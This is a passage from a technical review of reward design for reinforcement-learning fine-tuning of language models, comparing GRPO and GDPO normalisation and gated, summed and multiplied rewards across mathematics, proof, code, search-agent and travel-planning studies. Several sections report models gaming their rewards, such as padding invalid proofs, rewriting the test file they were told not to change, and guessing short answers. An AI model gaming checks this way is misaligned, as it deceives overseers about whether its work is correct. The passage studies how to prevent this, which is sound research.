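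They then tried to make a 7B model care more about correctness. One way was to lower the weight of the length reward. The other was to turn it into a conditioned reward, which only correct answers could earn. These are the results on the AIME 2024 competition:

| Who can earn the length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO answers over the limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
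| Before training | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any answer | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Any answer | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Any answer | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Correct answers only | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Correct answers only | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Correct answers only | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Making the reward conditional changed the model's behaviour far more than halving the weight, which barely changed it. With GDPO and a weight of 1, the conditional reward raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model trained with the conditional reward was still more accurate than before training and exceeded the limit far less often.

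The lower weight failed even though 0.5 satisfies the condition for a lexicographic order. A long correct answer earns 1 and a short wrong one earns 0.5, so the sum always puts correctness first. But when every answer to a hard problem is wrong, only the length reward varies. GRPO then cancels the weight, as it cancelled the coefficient in ALFWorld. GDPO keeps the weight, but nothing in that group offsets the push towards short answers. The training software discarded groups without any variation, but the published settings suggest that it checked only the total reward, so groups of wrong answers with different lengths would have stayed in.

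The conditioned reward removes this pressure. If every answer is wrong, every answer earns zero, whatever its length.

Liu and colleagues also report that the weight has a more predictable effect once the reward is conditional. This is true for GRPO, whose share of overlong answers rises steadily from 29.2% to 51.2%. For GDPO, however, the share jumps from 12.3% to 31.9% as the weight drops from 1 to 0.75, then hardly changes at lower weights. Their claim that GRPO fails to turn the looser limit into better accuracy holds only at a weight of 1. At 0.25, GRPO averages 70.6% over five mathematics benchmarks, close to GDPO's 71.2%.

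The AIME figures come from 30 problems with 16 answers each, and Liu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs for them. Across all five benchmarks, the conditioned reward raised GDPO's average accuracy by a smaller 1.6 points, from 68.8% to 70.4%.

The best independent support for GDPO comes from a similar task with repeated runs. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model with a tighter length limit. The length reward started to shrink at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. GDPO averaged 42.6% on four benchmarks and GRPO averaged 33.2%, and scores varied by about one point between training seeds. GDPO's answers were also shorter, at 487 tokens compared with 834. Both scored lower than the model did before this training, when it got 47.8% with answers of 2,212 tokens.

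Liu and colleagues also used the conditioned length reward for code, where a program had to pass every test to earn it. They added a third reward for running without errors. With all three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's answers had fewer bugs and broke the length limit less often. On the CodeContests benchmark, for example, both passed 65.6% of tests, but 2.5% of GDPO's programs had errors, compared with 3.9% of GRPO's.

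### Which reward should depend on which

Let $C$, $L$ and $F$ be 1 for a correct answer, an answer within the length limit and a well-formed answer, and 0 otherwise. The conditioned length reward and a format gate have the same structure but point in opposite directions:

$$R_{\text{length}} = C + w\,C L \qquad\qquad R_{\text{format}} = F + w\,F C$$

Any model can write less, so Liu and colleagues reward a response for staying within the length limit only if it also solves the problem. The easy reward therefore depends on the hard one. A format gate reverses this dependence, because correctness counts only if the software can read the output.

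Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, which keeps the model from collecting easy points and neglecting the rest. This doesn't work as a general rule, because it would be wrong for formats. If the format reward depended on correctness, a correct but malformed tool call would score higher than a well-formed wrong one, even though the software can't run the malformed call. A better rule is to make the other rewards conditional on avoiding whichever failure makes the output useless. A correct proof is still useful at 5,000 tokens, so the length reward can be conditional on correctness.

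As with a format gate, Ye and colleagues count a caption's score for clear and fluent language only if the caption is close enough in length to a reference caption. Without such a rule, a model can write very long captions to mention everything in the picture, or very short ones to avoid mistakes.

A format gate works badly while the model rarely passes it. Before training, only 4.74% of the 1.5B model's outputs were well-formed. If the training questions had been similar and failures independent, 82% of groups of four would have contained no well-formed output, and the model would have learned nothing from them under a gated reward. This is one reason to start with supervised fine-tuning, as the TripScore team did. Conditioning the easy reward on the hard one is less of a problem, since correct answers are still rewarded separately and the model can learn to be brief later.

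### What separate normalisation gives up

When almost every rollout passes a check, the one that fails can get a very large negative advantage. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the value for $k$ failures among $G$ passes, with a standard deviation that divides by $n-1$:

$$A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{G\,(G+k-1)}{k\,(G+k)}}$$

With eight failures among sixteen rollouts, each failure's normalised reward is −0.97. With two failures it is −2.56, and with one it is −3.75, or −3.87 if the standard deviation is calculated with $n$ rather than $n-1$ in the denominator.

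Suppose sixteen rollouts answer a mathematics question. Eight are correct, and one of those eight has a format error. All the others are well-formed, and both rewards have a weight of 1. The GDPO column shows the advantages before the batch step:

| Answer | Number | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO with reduced weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and well-formed | 7 | +1.13 | +1.26 | +0.63 |
| Wrong but well-formed | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.56 |
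| Correct but malformed | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 | +0.11 |

GDPO discourages the correct answer with a missing tag almost four times as strongly as each wrong answer. This may be what the designer wants if the missing tag makes the answer unusable. But if the check is unimportant or occasionally misfires, one failed check does a lot of damage. The batch step can make the penalty even larger late in training. If format is the only reward that still varies, and it varies in only one group in a hundred, the standard deviation of the batch is about 0.1, and dividing by it turns an advantage of −3.87 into about −39. Discarding groups without variation would prevent this.

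Graded scores have the same problem. In an example from He and colleagues, normalisation turns random differences of 0.05 in a reward the model has already mastered into advantages of 1.41, enough to reverse the order of two rollouts. They propose weighting each reward by how much it still varies across the batch relative to its mean. Wang, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the reward's average as a fraction of its possible range and $\gamma$ is 0.75 in their main comparison. This raised the average in their length-limit experiment from 42.6% to 49.9%, though answers grew to 856 tokens.

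The last column of the table applies their formula, assuming that the batch has the same averages as this group. The format weight falls to 0.125 and the correctness weight to 0.59, so training now slightly encourages the malformed answer. That is probably an improvement if the format check is a length limit or a style rule, but it is dangerous for a hard gate, because the weight shrinks as failures become rare, and for some checks the last few failures matter most.

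Separate normalisation does not guarantee a strict priority either. Suppose eight of sixteen rollouts are malformed, and the only correct one is among them. With weights of 1.1 for format and 1 for correctness, a plain sum gives 1.1 to every well-formed wrong answer and 1 to the malformed correct one, so format has priority. After separate normalisation, the correct answer gets +3.87 for correctness because it is the only one. Its total is 3.87 − 1.1, or +2.77, which is more than the 1.1 − 0.26, or +0.84, that each well-formed answer gets.

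The order flips because normalisation makes the gap between a pass and a failure depend on the share of failures $p$ in the group. The gap becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when half the group fails and 4.13 when one rollout in sixteen fails. The effect of a fixed weight therefore varies with the group's share of failures.

A large enough weight can restore the priority. The squares of $n$ normalised scores add up to $n$, so no two of them can differ by more than $\sqrt{2n}$, while a pass and a failure always differ by at least 2. Every passing output therefore ranks above every failing one in its group if

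$$w_{\text{gate}} > \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\; w_{\text{soft}}$$

For groups of sixteen, the gate needs 2.83 times the weight of the soft score, which is much milder than TripScore's penalty. When both rewards vary and are uncorrelated, quality would still account for about 11% of the variance in the group's combined reward, compared with less than 1% in the TripScore example. But the guarantee covers only groups with both passes and failures. When every output in a group fails, designers still have to withhold quality credit, as with a plain sum. Another option is to normalise quality only among the outputs that pass.

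With equal weights, GDPO gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues prove that, in very large groups, each of $K$ such rewards has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the final advantage, or about 0.45 for five rewards. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of agents that care for people with dementia, objects to this because safety becomes just one of five normalised rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

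In *What Broke & Why*, the developer Verma (2026) describes abandoning separate normalisation after four attempts to use it on a search agent. The method was also called GDPO but is unrelated to NVIDIA's. None of the attempts did better than a single total reward in which credit for good behaviour depended on a correct answer. Verma blames correlation between the rewards, because agents that search more find better evidence but also cost more. Only the conflict with cost fits that explanation, since rewards that rise together would reinforce each other. The attempts are also weak evidence against separate normalisation itself, because one crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and the variants also changed other parts of the reward.

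## Hints, code and length: making extra credit depend on correctness

In the GDPO experiments, the conditioned length reward gave credit only to correct answers. The same condition can apply to any soft score, but designers still have to decide whether a wrong answer keeps all, some or none of its extra credit, and whether that credit adds to the reward for correctness or multiplies it. Several studies from 2026 each trained models on the same task with more than one of these forms.

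### Extra credit for a well-argued proof

In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) trained models on three-part exam problems whose early parts prepare for the last. One problem defines a kind of walk over an eight-by-eight grid. Solvers must find the second point of a walk, then decide whether two given points can lie on the same walk, and finally prove that no walk covers the whole grid. During training, the prompt for the last part included solutions to the earlier parts as hints. The models got no hints in the test.

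Because the last part usually asks for a proof, software can't simply compare the answer with a key. A language model reads the proof alongside a human solution and returns a verdict $c$ of 0 or 1 and a process score $p$ from 1 to 5. The reward is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.6 + 0.4\,\min(1,\, p/4) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct proof earns at least 0.7, since $p$ is never below 1, and the full reward of 1 from a process score of 4 upwards. This is a hard gate. Tu and colleagues compared it with a soft gate, which lets wrong proofs keep some process credit, and with no gate, where the two parts simply add up. These are the results for a 7B model trained with expert-written hints:

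| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 | "Reward-hacking rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

Even without a gate, a correct proof should always have outscored a wrong one, because with the same weights a correct proof earns at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.4. As with the broken Lisbon files, the gate makes a difference in groups where every output fails. Tu and colleagues sampled only two proofs per problem, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time on equally hard problems would produce two wrong proofs in 49% of groups. Without the gate, training then favours whichever wrong proof reads better. Tu and colleagues point out that a model can copy the claim it has to prove and pad it with invalid steps.

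The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. With two rollouts, GRPO's advantages depend only on which reward is higher. Under the hard gate, changing the base reward of 0.6 doesn't change which proof gets the higher reward, so it should not affect training. Yet when Tu and colleagues tried base rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, accuracy was 42.75%, 45.65% and 42.03%. If they used the standard GRPO formula, these differences are due to chance. The comparison uses the highest of the three figures for the hard gate. With either of the others, the hard gate would have led the soft gate by less than two points.

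The process score also seems to contribute little by itself. When Tu and colleagues kept the gated reward but gave three models hints for a different problem, accuracy stayed within about two points of ordinary GRPO. With relevant hints from another language model, accuracy rose by 8 to 15 points.

### What the zero measures

Tu and colleagues define the reward-hacking rate as the share of wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more. They also instruct the judge never to score a wrong answer above 3, so under that rule the rate counts only wrong answers that score exactly 3.

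The 0% for the hard gate can't be a raw count of such answers. The average process score over all test answers was 3.89. If no wrong proof had reached 3, each would have scored 2 at most. Even with a 5 for every correct proof, the average could not have exceeded

$$0.4565 \times 5 + 0.5435 \times 2 = 3.37$$

Reaching 3.89 with the cap in place required nearly every wrong proof to score 3. The zero probably means that wrong proofs earned no reward for their process scores, which is true under any hard gate by definition. It doesn't show that the model stopped writing plausible but invalid proofs.

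The gate is also only as reliable as the judge's verdict on correctness. An invalid proof that the judge accepts still earns at least 0.7. Two authors graded 20 randomly chosen proofs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with 19 of them.

### When the correctness check can be fooled

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a soft score that changes during training. A second model, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the trained model's outputs from demonstrations, and the soft score $D$ is its estimated probability that an output is a demonstration. They compared the product $C \times D$ with the sum $C + D$, where $C$ is 1 if the output passes the automatic check.

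One task was to fix bugs in Python programs, with human programmers' patches as the demonstrations. Training on the tests alone produced a model that often rewrote whole programs. Training on the product raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the sum worked about equally well.

The other task, countdown code, asks the model to combine three or four numbers into a target value. The model returns a solution file and a test file, which it is told not to change. The training reward runs the solution against the returned test file, so a model can pass by rewriting the test. Damani and colleagues measured cheating as the pass rate on the returned test minus the pass rate on the original. Trained on the check alone, the model stopped solving the arithmetic and edited the test instead. With the product as the reward, true accuracy rose from 20%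 to 60% and cheating stayed at about 1%, while the sum did much worse.

A small example shows why. Suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5 and recognises edited tests almost every time:

| Output | C | D | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the puzzle | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and fails | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edits the test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Under the sum, a model that solves 20% of puzzles earns 0.7 on average if it tries honestly and 1.02 if it cheats. Trying honestly earns more than cheating only once the model solves more than 52% of puzzles. Under the product, the same model earns 0.1 on average if it tries honestly and 0.02 if it cheats, and the threshold falls to 4%.

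In this task, the correctness check is the part a model can exploit, and the discriminator acts as the gate. Multiplying the two scores allows this because either one can reduce the reward to zero. H2R's formula wouldn't have helped, since an edited test would count as correct and earn at least the base reward.

In bug fixing, the model can't change the tests, and $D$ never exceeds 1, so even the sum ranks every working patch above every broken one. When all patches in a group fail, the sum pushes the model towards small, human-looking edits, which is reasonable for a model learning to repair code. The sum is safe here for the same reason that Yu's credit for well-formatted wrong answers did no harm in school mathematics.

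The protection in countdown code depends on the demonstrations, which another model wrote. About 10% of them contained edited tests. A perfect discriminator compares how often a feature appears in the demonstrations and in the model's outputs, so it would penalise cheating only when cheating was more common in the outputs. Damani and colleagues saw this kind of correction around step 30, when cheating rose briefly and then fell. Keeping the model close to its starting version, a common safeguard, did not prevent cheating, which stayed above 96% at all three strengths they tried.

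They also point out that the soft score in a product should not be negative. The expected reward is the pass rate times the average soft score of passing outputs. If that average is negative, as it is when the score is a log probability, passing earns less on average than failing, and training lowers the pass rate.

### A search agent with a rising reward and falling accuracy

Verma first trained the search agent on a plain sum of five parts. The main part was F1, which scores the answer's word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 1. The agent also got a bonus when the retrieved text supported its answer, and lost points for making many searches, repeating searches and writing malformed calls.

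By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of exactly right answers on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Suspecting that the length limit was cutting off answers, Verma doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The new reward made the other four parts depend on the answer:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

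Here $B$ is the bonus minus the deductions, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. The factor in front of $B$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when the answer is perfect. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. Verma also argues that new weights would only have moved the problem, because a wrong answer can always earn points for good behaviour when the terms are added. This argument rests on the formula, since the remedy that had failed was the longer answer limit, not new weights.

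In later comparisons, the gate still looks helpful but less decisive. An agent trained on an ungated sum did worse than the gated one but did not collapse, while an agent trained on F1 alone collapsed after about 600 steps. A gate of constant strength gave the worst results among the changes to the reward's structure. Small differences between these runs mean little, because two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%.

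A smooth gate is useful in GRPO because it gives partial credit to a nearly right answer, so the model can still learn from groups without a perfect answer. Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter in GRPO, which never takes the reward's derivative.

Gating a deduction, unlike gating a bonus, exempts completely wrong answers from a penalty. Since the formula equals $F_1(1 + \sigma(F_1)B)$, a completely wrong answer scores zero whether the model searched once or twenty times. If the deductions exceed the bonus by more than 1.37, even a perfect answer scores below zero, and so below a completely wrong one. A designer who gates penalties should therefore limit their total size.

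Verma also warns that the gate leaves the model nothing to learn from when F1 is close to zero on almost every rollout, as a format gate does when the model rarely passes it. Besides supervised fine-tuning, the suggested remedies are partial credit and easier tasks at the start. Another is to tighten the reward in stages, as some developers of AI travel agents do.

H2R's hints may have helped in the same way. Before training, a 7B model solved about 21% of the final questions without hints and about 30% with expert hints. If all the problems were equally hard, the hints would raise the share of two-proof groups with at least one correct proof from 37% to 51%.

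### When a smaller weight is enough

Lowering the weight of the extra reward seems simpler than adding a gate. Li, Woo and colleagues, who ran the brevity experiments described at the start, work out when this is safe. The simplest version of their model has two ways to respond to a prompt. An honest attempt earns the main reward of 1 with probability $\rho$ and nothing otherwise. A shortcut always earns the extra reward, which has weight $w$, but never the main reward.

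The honest attempt earns $\rho$ on average and the shortcut earns $w$. With equal weights, the shortcut wins even if honest attempts succeed 90% of the time. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO, when it follows its average update, then ends up choosing the shortcut from any starting point. Some tasks allow responses that earn both rewards, and short correct solutions are an example. If $\eta$ is the chance of such a response under either strategy, the honest attempt's lead is

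$$(1-\eta)(\rho - w)$$

This changes the size of the lead but not the break-even point. Without division by the standard deviation, a weight is therefore safe if it is below the success rate of honest attempts.

Under GRPO the limit is different. They calculated it for groups of eight, in the version where no response earns both rewards:

| Success rate of honest attempts | Largest safe weight without division | GRPO, model starts mostly honest | GRPO, model starts mostly with the shortcut |
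|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | None |

GRPO tolerates larger weights on easy prompts. If seven honest attempts succeed, a lone shortcut gets a strongly negative advantage even when its reward is only slightly lower. On hard prompts, even small weights can favor the shortcut. When no honest attempt in the group succeeds, the only rewards are 0 and $w$, so the weight cancels out of the advantage, as the coefficient did in ALFWorld. In the cell marked "None", even a weight of 0.001 led to the shortcut.

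Training sets mix easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe for most prompts can fail on the rest.

Their experiments with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the extra reward only partly fit this account. In one experiment, the extra reward went to negative final answers, which are right for about 5% of the problems. The 4B model scored 0.616 on pass@4, close to the 0.634 it reached when trained on correctness alone, but the 1.7B model fell to 0.040. When the extra reward went to brevity instead, both models scored only about 0.2. The larger model did better in the first experiment even though its pass@4 before training was lower (0.076 compared with 0.140), so a higher initial success rate can't explain the difference. It may have learned to solve the problems before it found the shortcut of giving negative answers.

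Their alternative, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays the extra reward only when the main one, the "anchor", is satisfied:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

$R_P$ is the main reward and $R_A$ is the extra one, each 0 or 1. The experiments use $\lambda = 1$, so a short correct answer scores 1, a long correct answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. A shortcut now scores the same as a failed attempt, so its advantage is never positive. In the two-strategy model, GRPO's average update leads to honest attempts for any $\lambda$ above zero, as long as those attempts sometimes succeed.

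| Model and extra reward | Pass@4, correctness only | Pass@4, equal-weight sum | Pass@4, gated | Effect of gating on length or running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, short answers | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.453 | 328 to 220 tokens |
| 4B, short answers | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 | 310 to 175 tokens |
| 1.7B, fast programs | 0.325 | 0.096 | 0.355 | 359 to 307 ms |
| 4B, fast programs | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 | 486 to 434 ms |

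The gate prevents the collapse, but brevity still costs three to five points in mathematics.

The reward for long correct answers matters as much as the gate. Li, Woo and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 only when an answer was both correct and short, the product of the two checks. Although wrong answers scored 0, pass@4 fell to 0.142 for the smaller model and 0.219 for the larger one. Both models learned to guess in about nine tokens, because a guess is always short and sometimes right, while a careful solution that ran over the limit scored 0. H2R's 0.6 and the gated reward's 0.5 avoid this by rewarding every correct answer.

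The method can also choose the anchor. It trains the model briefly on each reward alone and picks the reward that moves the model least from its starting behaviour, on the theory that shortcuts require unusual outputs. It picked correctness in every setting, and the extra rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far. As Li, Woo and colleagues acknowledge, moving the model only a little doesn't prove that a reward measures the real goal. Designers who already know which requirement comes first don't need this step.

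### Products for graded scores

Chat replies are rarely just right or wrong, so a designer who wants shorter ones has no obvious place to put a gate. Li, Lou and colleagues, who found that multiplying by a length score worked better than adding it, show how their product relates to a gate. Suppose the gated version deducts a length penalty only from correct answers, and write the penalty as $S - 1$, where $S$ is the length score in the product:

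$$R_{\text{gate}} = R + \mathbb{1}[R = 1]\,(S - 1) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{product}} = R\,S$$

For pass-or-fail rewards, the gate and the product give the same result. Both give 0 when $R$ is 0, and both give $S$ when $R$ is 1, since the gate is then $1 + S - 1 = S$.

The gate and the product give different results when $R$ can take values between 0 and 1. A gate then needs a threshold, such as applying the length penalty only to replies that score above 0.5. Suppose $S$ is 0.75. A reply with a quality of 0.49 keeps its 0.49, but one with a quality of 0.51 loses 0.25 and gets 0.26, so a small improvement in quality nearly halves the reward. Under the product, the same replies get 0.37 and 0.38, so the better reply still gets the higher reward.

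Li, Lou and colleagues tried several thresholds on chat models. All of them led to a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO, and the replies became shorter than the untrained model's. The product matched GRPO's task reward. They attribute the thresholds' worse results to the jump in reward at the threshold, but that may not be the whole explanation. If they kept the weak penalty from their main chat experiment, the jump was only about 0.001, which matters only in groups where the scores are almost equal.

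A bonus would avoid the perverse drop, because crossing the threshold would then raise the reward. Near the threshold, though, noise in the quality score would still have an unusually large effect on the reward.

Their full method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), uses this length score:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, so hard problems get a larger length allowance. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value for mathematics and code, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer half that length keeps 86%, and an answer twice that length keeps 60%. They set $\alpha$ to the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always gets at least the group's average reward. They also discard groups in which every answer gets the top score, because length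 alone would determine the advantages there.

The results, with the average number of tokens in brackets, are:

| Test and model | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics, 7B | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| LiveCodeBench programming, 7B | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard chat, 8B | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
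| AlpacaEval chat, 4B | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

GR3 cut length by about a third in mathematics and code and by about half in chat, and scored lower than GRPO only on the programming test. In chat, $\alpha$ was 0.00133, so doubling a reply from average length lowers its reward by about 0.13%. This small penalty can have a large effect because GRPO magnifies small differences between replies of similar quality.

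The mathematics results are little help in comparing products with gates, because the two forms are equivalent when the task reward is pass-or-fail. GR3 differs from earlier gated methods in how it measures length. One rival also penalised length only in correct answers, but measured it in standard deviations from the group's average. On easy problems the answers have nearly the same length, so even a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. After 800 steps, two versions of this method scored 76.0% and 60.5% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 87.2% for GRPO and 88.7% for GR3. Even with a gate, a badly scaled length score can teach the model to cut steps it needs. In one example, the model squeezed its working into a single garbled line and gave the wrong answer.

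### The same four outputs under each form

Let $c$ be a graded score for correctness and $q$ the extra credit, both from 0 to 1. With the soft gate in this table, a completely wrong output keeps half of its extra credit.

| Form | Correct, well written (c = 1, q = 1) | Correct, badly written (c = 1, q = 0.25) | Half right, well written (c = 0.5, q = 1) | Wrong, well written (c = 0, q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
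| No gate: 0.6c + 0.4q | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Soft gate: 0.6c + 0.4q(0.5 + 0.5c) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hard gate: 0.6 + 0.4q if c = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Product with base pay: c(0.6 + 0.4q) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain product: cq | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the plain product ranks the half-right output above a correct one, because it gives no reward for correctness alone. The hard gate and the product with a base reward differ only on the half-right output, which gets 0 under the first and 0.5 under the second.

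## Travel agents trained on TravelPlanner: partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

A model that never passes a gate learns nothing from it. This problem is severe on TravelPlanner, because a plan succeeds only if it meets every commonsense constraint and every constraint set by the user, up to 13 in total. The agent also has to find the flights, hotels and restaurants with search tools before it can write a plan. Without training on the task, Qwen3-8B succeeded on none of the 1,000 test requests, and Qwen3-32B succeeded on 0.6%.

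*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained both models and varied how much credit a plan earns for meeting only some of the constraints.

### Planner-R1's reward

The reward puts five terms behind one format gate:

$$R = F\,(\lambda_1 c + \lambda_2 u + \lambda_3 C + \lambda_4 U + \lambda_5 CU)$$

$F$ is 1 if the plan is valid JSON with the required fields. The shares of commonsense and user constraints that the plan meets are $c$ and $u$. $C$ is 1 only if it meets every commonsense constraint, $U$ is 1 only if it meets every user constraint, and their product $CU$ is 1 only for a successful plan. The weights $\lambda$ set how much partial credit there is:

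| Stage | Weights | What earns credit | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Each constraint, each complete category, success | 5 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | Each complete category, success | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Success only | 1 |

Zhu and colleagues trained with GRPO on 180 requests, with eight rollouts per request and no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. They ran each setting five times for 500 steps. The curriculum in the last row moved through the three stages in order. These are the final pass rates with 95% confidence intervals:

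| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Stage 2 | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Stage 3 | 0.0% | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| Curriculum | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

The 8B model needed partial credit, while the 32B model did about equally well with any of the rewards. The paper's best result, 56.9%, came from training the 32B model for 2,000 steps on Stage 1. The 8B model reached 56.4% after 3,000 steps, and needed less than a third of the computation to reach 90% of the 32B model's peak. GPT-5 scored 21.2% with the same tools. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier system reached 93.9% by passing the constraints to an external solver, so these figures measure how well a model can learn to plan by itself.

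All five 8B runs trained with the Stage 3 reward produced no readable plans in the test. Stage 3 gives zero to a readable plan that breaks one rule, the same as for no plan at all, so the model never learned even the format. Under Stage 1, if only one rollout in a group of eight earns any reward, by being readable and meeting at least one constraint, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 however bad the trip is. The failing plans that score highest are closer to success, unlike in ALFWorld, where the bonus also gave credit to failing attempts but the highest-scoring ones were further from success.

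A plan still earns partial credit only if it passes the format gate. The 8B model must have written a readable plan occasionally during training, or it would have learned nothing from Stage 1 either.

### Models that sometimes pass before training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the same kinds of reward on the same benchmark, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model, then ran GRPO on about 1,000 synthetic requests. A separate model converted each finished plan into JSON, so the agents didn't have to learn that format.

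| Final pass rate | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| All sub-scores added, as in Stage 1 | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Complete categories and success, as in Stage 2 | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Success only, as in Stage 3 | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| From all sub-scores to success only | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The all-or-nothing reward that ruined Planner-R1's 8B model worked here for a model less than a fifth of its size. The likely reason is how often each model succeeded before reinforcement learning began. If every request were equally hard, a model with pass rate $p$ would produce at least one success in a share $1-(1-p)^8$ of its groups of eight:

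| Model | Pass rate at the start | Groups with a success | Pass rate after all-or-nothing training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 6.9% | 44% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 12.2% | 65% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 19.7% | 83% | 60.9% |

Even 5% seems to be enough for a large model, though the wide interval for Qwen3-32B suggests that some runs started slowly. A model's initial pass rate explains the results of both studies better than its size does, so the studies agree more than their summaries suggest. In those summaries, Zhu and colleagues conclude that small models need dense rewards, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reward design depends on scale.

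A third travel agent supports this, because it also started from Qwen3-8B. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTravel*, built a planner for the business-travel app of the ride-hailing company DiDi and trained it on an all-or-nothing reward. One verifier checks whether the whole trip is feasible in time and space. If it is, a second compares the plan with what the search tools returned at each turn:

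$$R = V_{\text{trip}} \times V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_{t-1}$$

Each $V$ is 0 or 1. Before training, Qwen3-8B passed 5% to 29% of DiDi's own test requests, depending on the type of request. Training with the all-or-nothing reward, without fine-tuning first, raised the range to 17% to 54%. Fine-tuning the model beforehand improved the results for five of the six types of request.

Replaying failed requests is one of several changes, besides partial credit, that can help a model that rarely passes. Ning and colleagues store the requests on which every rollout failed and retry them later, when the model has improved. Without this replay, the pass rate on hard requests fell from 20.2% to 8.8% where users had stated no preferences, and from 21.4% to 8.8% where they had. Both results are below the roughly 12.5% the model scored before reinforcement learning. However, an ordinary GRPO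 run from the same starting point, also without replay, got 13.5% and 15.8%, so some of the drop may be chance.

They also discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. With eight rewards of 0 or 1, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33, so the filter removes only groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed.

Including easier requests in training also helps. Wu and colleagues' 3B model reached 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% when trained on hard requests alone. Both runs began with partial credit, but this did not make up for the lack of easier requests in the hard-only run.

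### A plan that breaks one rule

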